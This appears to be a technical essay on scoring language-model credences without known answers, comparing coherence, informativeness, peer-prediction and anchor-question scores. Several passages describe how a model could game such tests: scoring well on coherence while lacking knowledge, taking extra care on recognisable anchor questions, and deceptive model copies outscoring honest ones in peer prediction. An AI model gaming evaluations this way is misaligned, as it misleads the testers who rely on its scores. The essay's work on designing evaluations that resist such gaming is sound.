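| The capital is Canberra | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.7 |
| The capital is Sydney | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.3 |
| The capital is Melbourne | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.1 |
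| The capital is Perth | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.1 |

Uniform assent gives every statement a credence of 1, uniform denial gives 0, and constant half gives 0.5. The single-world answer happens to be right about whales and wrong about the rest. The informed respondent leans the right way on every statement but is slightly incoherent, because its credences add up to 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2 on the three questions. A good score should rank this respondent first.

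### Comparing incoherence with the best constant answer

The simplest correction asks how much more coherent a respondent is than someone who gives the same credence to everything:

relative coherence = 1 − (respondent's incoherence) / (incoherence of the best constant answer).

We can measure incoherence by the squared distance to the nearest coherent credences. If someone gives credence x to each of a question's k options, the squared distance is (kx − 1)²/k. Over the three questions this adds up to 8x² − 6x + 1.25, which has its minimum of 0.125 at x = 3/8. The share of true statements is also 3/8, since three of the eight are true. The minimizing x and the share of true statements always match when each question has exactly one true option, because both equal the number of questions divided by the number of statements.

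The informed respondent's squared distance is 0.02, which gives a relative coherence of 0.84. Constant half scores −1, uniform denial −9 and uniform assent −25. But the even split and the single-world answer both score 1, more than the informed respondent, because they are perfectly coherent.

This score also fails on some tests. If every question is a statement and its negation, answering one half every time is perfectly coherent, and the formula divides by zero. Mixing question types avoids that, but the divisor can still be very small. With one three-option and one four-option question, the best constant answer's squared distance from coherence is only 0.012. A respondent whose credences add up to 1.2 on both questions would score −0.96, however well informed they were. Subtracting the two distances instead of dividing them always gives a number, but no respondent can score better than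 a constant answer that is perfectly coherent.

### Rewarding confident answers

Constant half is uninformative because it never commits to anything, so a tester could give credit for commitment. Dragonevskiy measures the informativeness of a credence p as

1 − H(p)/H(0.5), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is largest at 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1. Constant half therefore scores 0, and the informed respondent averages 0.31. The even split averages 0.09, because a credence of 0.25 counts as a mild commitment to "no". For a question with k options, a tester can instead divide the entropy of the whole answer by its maximum, log₂ k. The even split then scores 0 too.

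Uniform assent, uniform denial and the single-world answer all get this term's maximum value of 1. Therefore, if the term were added to a coherence score, no answer could score higher than the single-world answer. The confidence term in contrast-consistent search has the same effect.

Informativeness is more useful as a diagnostic alongside the coherence score. Dragonevskiy used it this way to detect Qwen2.5-7B's misplaced confidence. Qwen2.5-1.5B's informativeness was mostly between 0.3 and 0.7, so Dragonevskiy thinks that model's low incoherence on some checks more likely reflects honest uncertainty.

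### Rewarding answers that vary

Uniform assent is confident but never changes. We can catch this by comparing the entropy of the average credence with the average entropy of the separate credences:

entropy gap = H(average credence) − average of H(credence).

If every credence is the same, the two terms are equal and the gap is zero, so a constant answer gets no credit. The gap is large when the answers are each confident but split between yes and no. In information theory, this gap is the mutual information between the statement and the answer. It measures how much we learn about a respondent's answer by being told which statement they were asked about.

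The informed respondent has an entropy gap of 0.30, but the single-world answer has a gap of 0.95, because the formula does not depend on which statements receive a confident yes. The same problem occurred in Ding's small Transformer when a reward for balanced answers led it to follow another pattern unrelated to the task.

The entropy gap also penalises correct answers when most statements have the same truth value. If 99 of 100 statements are true, a respondent who gets everything right with full confidence scores only 0.08, while one who labels half of them true and half false at random scores 1. Adding the negation of every statement solves this, because coherent credences then always average 0.5. But this also makes the first term 1 for all coherent answers, so the entropy gap equals average informativeness and the single-world answer again gets full marks.

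### Agreement beyond chance

Comparing a respondent's answers with a second respondent's might show whether confident answers are arbitrary, which the first respondent's credences can't do alone. Economists and computer scientists have studied peer prediction, which uses such comparisons to reward people for their reports when nobody knows the truth.

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, considered workers who label images or students who grade each other's homework. Paying them for agreement invites everyone to call every image clean without looking. With several tasks per worker, however, it is possible to estimate how often two workers would agree anyway and subtract that. If x and y are two workers' reports on a shared task, written as 1 or 0, the reward is

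[xy + (1 − x)(1 − y)] − [x̄ȳ + (1 − x̄)(1 − ȳ)].

The first bracket is 1 if the reports match and 0 if they don't. In the second, x̄ and ȳ are the two workers' average reports on other tasks, with no task used for both averages. The second bracket is therefore how often we would expect two people to agree if they tossed coins that came up 1 with those probabilities.

*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which two workers both answer 1 on a shared task. The first worker also answered 0 on another task, and the second answered 0 on one further task and 1 on another. Comparing the first worker's other answer with each of the second's gives a match half the time, so chance agreement is 0.5 and each worker earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If both had answered 1 to everything, chance agreement would be 1 and they would earn nothing.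 Random guessing also earns nothing on average.

Suppose each worker is right with probability p, and a share h of the tasks have the true answer 1. The expected reward is 2(2p − 1)²h(1 − h). For workers who are right 80% of the time, this is 0.18 when the true answers are evenly balanced but only 0.007 when 99% of them are the same. Dasgupta and Ghosh point out that larger payments can make up for this, as long as the imbalance has a known limit. Scaling up a score doesn't help a tester, because it scales up the noise too.

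Simple agreement works less well with more than two possible reports. If one grader gives an essay 2 out of 5, a second grader becomes more likely to give it 1 or 3, not just 2. Graders could score higher by merging neighbouring grades, for instance by reporting 1 whenever they think an essay deserves 1 or 2. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 peer assessments from online courses. The condition that makes simple agreement safe held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none with more. Credences rounded to the nearest tenth would probably have the same problem.

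Their solution uses the matrix

Δᵢⱼ = P(first reports i and second reports j) − P(first reports i) × P(second reports j).

The correlated agreement mechanism uses a matrix with an entry for each pair of reports. An entry is positive when the two reports occur together more often than they would by chance, and the mechanism counts any pair with a positive entry as a match. No strategy earns more than honest reporting. Every row and column of the matrix adds up to zero, so anyone whose reports don't depend on the task has an expected reward of zero, whatever the other person does.

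### What agreement still rewards

We can apply the two-report formula to credences by treating each credence as the chance of answering yes. If we average the score over all the statements, and compute x̄ and ȳ over the same statements, the result is twice the covariance between the two respondents' credences. A respondent who gives every statement the same credence scores zero, because the covariance is then zero.

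The scores for other answers depend on the peer. If the peer is independent and gives the right answer 80% of the time, the informed respondent scores 0.17 and the single-world answer scores −0.02. But if each respondent's peer is a copy of itself, the single-world answer scores 0.47 and the informed respondent scores 0.18. A tester who uses two runs of one model as each other's peers is therefore measuring whether the model repeats itself. *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019) defines a good mechanism as one that must reward honesty strictly more than uninformative reports only when each person has at least one informative peer.

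Two respondents who both reverse every answer also agree perfectly. Shnayder and colleagues think this is unlikely among people, because it requires coordination and scores no higher than answering honestly. The problem is more serious for models that share training data, because they can learn the same mistakes without coordinating.

Respondents can also agree by using a feature of the task unrelated to the question. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, give the example of students who grade essays by length. They prove that no general mechanism based on reports alone can guarantee that honest evaluation earns the highest reward, because it cannot distinguish the information it is meant to collect from any other information the respondents share. If half the essays are long and all students grade by length, they agree perfectly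 and earn 0.5 each, while students who read carefully and are right 80% of the time earn 0.18.

Shnayder and colleagues reply that honest evaluation still scores highest when it produces more agreement beyond chance than reporting any other feature would. This reply is reasonable for questions on which careful readers nearly always agree, but a tester needs the method least for those questions.

The even split benefits slightly from such a feature. It scores 0.02 with the informed peer because it gives lower credences to statements from the four-option question, which are less likely to be true. A tester can remove this advantage by calculating chance agreement separately for each type of question.

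### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction to written answers. A language model called the expert estimates the probability of one model's answer, B, before and after reading another model's answer, A. The score for A is

log P(B given A) − log P(B).

An answer that could have been written for any question doesn't help the expert predict B, so it should score about zero. The expert doesn't have to be able to identify the right answer, and it can be much smaller than the models it scores.

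The researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer high-scoring answers over low-scoring ones, using an expert with only 135 million parameters, and recovered most of the lost accuracy. Asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly worked less well.

The score tracked accuracy much better in some subjects than in others. Its correlation with accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. We would expect a negative correlation if models shared popular misconceptions, since a common mistake is easy to predict from another answer that makes it. Qiu and colleagues haven't tested this explanation.

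In tests of peer prediction with four copies of one model and a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive copy scored worse than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive copies scored better. With a smaller expert, honest copies still scored better when two of the four were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were. Peer prediction can therefore replace known answers only where a tester has some other reason to believe most of the peers are informed and honest.

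### Scoring anchor questions

If the tester knows some of the answers, a proper scoring rule can use them directly. The usual formula compares the respondent's Brier score with that of a constant answer equal to the share of true statements, known as the base rate:

anchor skill = 1 − (respondent's Brier score) / (Brier score of the base-rate answer).

A perfect respondent scores 1, and the base-rate answer scores 0. No constant answer can score above 0, because the base rate is the constant with the lowest Brier score.

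In the example, the base-rate answer is 3/8 and has a Brier score of 0.234. The informed respondent's Brier score is 0.048, which gives a skill of 0.80. The next table gives all the scores when all eight statements are used as anchors.

| Respondent | Relative coherence | Informativeness | Entropy gap | Agreement with a copy | Agreement with an informed peer | Anchor skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
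| Uniform assent | −25 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.67 |
| Uniform denial | −9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.60 |
| Constant half | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.07 |
| Even split | 1 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Single-world answer | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.47 | −0.02 | −1.13 |
| Informed respondent | 0.84 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.80 |

Only two scores, anchor skill and agreement with an informed peer, rank the informed respondent first. Both use information from outside the respondent's own answers, which is necessary according to the argument about possible worlds in the first section.

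The even split has a small positive skill, again because the number of options is a clue to the base rate. Using a separate base rate for each type of question reduces the even split's skill to 0 and leaves the informed respondent with 0.78. A single-world answer that happens to pick the true world would still get a perfect score. One in 16 possible worlds is the true one on this test, so a real test needs many more anchors.

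Known answers are expensive, so a scheme may check only some reports against a trusted evaluator. Gao and colleagues compared two ways to reward the remaining reports: using peers' reports to score them, or paying a flat amount. The flat payment scheme needed fewer checks to make honest effort the best choice, because when peers' reports affect the reward, the checks must also outweigh what people can gain by coordinating on reports that take less effort.

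Dasgupta and Ghosh consider random checking very wasteful at the scale needed to motivate workers. They also show that peer prediction becomes much safer if each task has even a small chance of including a trusted worker whom nobody can identify. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) scores mechanisms on a common scale, where 1 means a mechanism works as well as checking every task and 0 means it works no better than checking none.

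These results are about paying people who would rather avoid effort. Language models don't save themselves work by grading essays by length, so the exact number of checks doesn't apply to them. But models may also agree for the wrong reason, and checking their answers against known ones is the direct way to detect this.

### How a weighted sum can be gamed

Anchor skill measures knowledge and relative coherence measures consistency, so a tester may want to combine them, most obviously in a weighted sum. With equal weights, the informed respondent scores 0.82 and the even split scores 0.53.

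But suppose the informed respondent had overstated every credence by a further 0.1, giving, for example, 1.0 and 0.3 for whales. Anchor skill would fall only to 0.71, because the credences would still lean the right way on every statement. Relative coherence would fall to −0.44, and the combined score to 0.14. The respondent could then almost quadruple its score by ignoring what it knows and giving the even split.

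The same thing can happen with the sum that Dragonevskiy used to choose between versions of a model during training:

(1 − accuracy on facts) + negation incoherence + profit across formats.

For the models trained only on facts, the average results on held-out statements add up to 0.57, where lower is better. A model that picked an arbitrary world and stuck to it in every format would be about 50% accurate and perfectly coherent, for a total of 0.50. It would therefore score better than a model that is right five times out of six. This problem did not arise in the main experiment, where the training also rewarded correct answers.

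Changing the weights doesn't remove the problem. In any weighted sum of coherence and knowledge, a model can make up for missing knowledge with enough coherence, and training will lead it to do so whenever coherence is easier to acquire.

### Thresholds and separate scores

A threshold prevents the exchange by giving no credit for coherence until a model has done clearly better than chance on the anchors. With 50 yes-or-no anchors, half of them true, a tester could require 33 correct answers. A model guessing at random would pass about 1.6% of the time, and a model that is right 80% of the time would pass about 99% of the time. A model that always answered yes, or always answered no, would get exactly 25 right and fail.

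A model that passes the accuracy threshold can still earn full credit for coherence by answering the other questions as if an arbitrary possible world were the real one. It can do this without dishonesty, since it might know the answers to the easy questions and guess consistently on the hard ones. A threshold works best when it applies separately to each subject and level of difficulty, so that a model can't get credit for coherent answers about chemistry by knowing geography.

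The safest option is to report the scores separately. Matta and colleagues use three groups of measures, which test whether a model's confidence obeys the laws of probability, stays the same when the wording changes, and helps to tell right answers from wrong ones. A single number would have hidden part of what they found for one Qwen model.

| Measure | Stated confidence | Agreement among repeated answers |
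|---|---|---|
| More confident in the whole question than in its easier second step | 4.9% | 31.0% |
| Chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.559 | 0.825 |

Stated confidence looks much more coherent on the first measure only because it is nearly always close to 1. The second measure, on which any constant answer scores 0.5, shows that stated confidence contains little information. An average of the two rows would depend mainly on how the tester scaled them.

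Separate scores are harder to use as a training signal or for ranking many models. In those cases, a tester can rank models by anchor skill and use coherence only to choose between models with about equal skill.

### Anchors that don't represent the hard questions

Anchor skill directly measures only knowledge of the anchors, although the test is meant for the other questions. Dasgupta and Ghosh mention a similar worry from online education, where students may do their best on the screening assignments that qualify them to grade and then take less care with real homework. A model that recognises anchors could likewise take more care with them than with the other questions. Even without such a strategy, a model may do better on anchors because questions with known answers are usually easier and more common in training data.

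The best remedy is to draw the anchors from the hard questions. Experts could spend several days each on a small random sample, large enough to estimate how a model does on the whole test. Forecasting questions become anchors without expert work once their outcomes are known. In both cases the tester should choose the sample after the model has answered, so that the model can't treat those questions differently.

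An anchor can also settle statements that are logically connected to it. Suppose a model gives credence 0.9 to a hard claim P, and P implies Q. If experts establish that Q is false, P must be false too, so the tester can grade the model's credence in P even though nobody could settle P directly. If the statements are independent, settling five of 20 leaves the other 15 as open as before.

If experts can't settle any of the hard questions, a tester can still sort the anchors by difficulty and see how quickly the model's skill declines as they get harder. A model whose skill has fallen to zero on the hardest anchors deserves no credit for coherent answers to even harder questions. Steady skill on the hardest anchors is encouraging, but it doesn't guarantee skill on harder questions.

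### Scores that punish honest ignorance

A respondent who has no evidence about a yes-or-no question should answer 0.5, but informativeness and the entropy gap both reward answers further from 0.5. Adding either to a proper scoring rule can also distort the answers of respondents who do have evidence.

We can see this with (2x − 1)², a simpler measure of informativeness that is also 0 at a credence of 0.5 and 1 at 0 or 1. Suppose someone's real credence is p, they report x, and the tester subtracts μ times this measure from the squared error. The expected penalty is

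p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² − μ(2x − 1)².

If μ is below 0.25, this is smallest at x = (p − 2μ)/(1 − 4μ), or at whichever of 0 and 1 is nearer if the formula gives a value outside that range. With a real credence of 0.6, the best report is 0.67 when μ is 0.1 and 1 when μ is 0.2, so even a modest reward for confidence can make it best to report certainty.

Anchor skill doesn't have this fault, because the Brier score is proper. A model that honestly reports 0.5 earns little or no credit, but guessing would lower its expected score. A tester who wants to reward knowledge without discouraging honesty should therefore use a proper rule by itself, with anchors an informed model could be expected to answer.

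### Intervals of credence

A credence of 0.5 can mean that a model knows a coin is fair or that it knows nothing about the question. An interval can express the difference. Wheeler's *A Gentle Approach to Imprecise Probability* treats the two ends of an interval as betting prices, following a proposal by Smith and Williams. Someone with the interval 0.3 to 0.7 will pay up to $0.30 for a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true, and will sell one for $0.70 or more. Between those prices, they don't have to do either. For a coin known to be fair, both prices are $0.50.

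Intervals avoid a guaranteed loss exactly when some coherent set of credences fits inside them. Intervals of 0.6 to 0.7 for P and 0.5 to 0.6 for not-P fail, because the holder would pay $1.10 for two tickets, one on P and one on not-P, that together return $1. Intervals of 0.3 to 0.7 for both P and not-P pass, because credences of 0.5 and 0.5 fit inside them.

This creates a new trivial answer, the interval from 0 to 1 for everything. A respondent who gives it can never lose money and commits to nothing. Widening intervals can also hide incoherence. The informed respondent's credences of 0.9 and 0.2 about whales are incoherent, but intervals of 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.2 pass because they contain the coherent credences 0.85 and 0.15. If we turn each credence in a list into an interval by adding the same margin on both sides, the smallest margin that makes the list pass equals the largest-change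 measure of incoherence.

A tester therefore has to penalise width, which brings back the incentive to be overconfident. Dragonevskiy proposes rewarding narrow intervals in training while letting bettors profit from intervals that are too narrow on anchor questions, and conjectures that the width would settle at the uncertainty the evidence justifies. This is untested, because Dragonevskiy's experiments trained only single credences.

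Intervals also leave some decisions open. Wheeler describes a choice between a bet that pays 1 if a statement is true, a bet that pays 1 if it is false, and a guaranteed 0.4. With an interval of 0.3 to 0.7, each bet could be worth as little as 0.3, so someone who compares worst cases takes the 0.4. But at any probability, one of the bets is worth at least 0.5, so someone who accepts only options that are best at some probability in the interval rejects the 0.4. Anyone relying on a model's interval has to choose between such rules, while a single credence would settle the decision.

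A practical compromise is to ask the model for both single credences and intervals. The tester can score the single credences on the anchors with a proper rule, and use the interval widths only to decide which of the remaining questions to send to experts.
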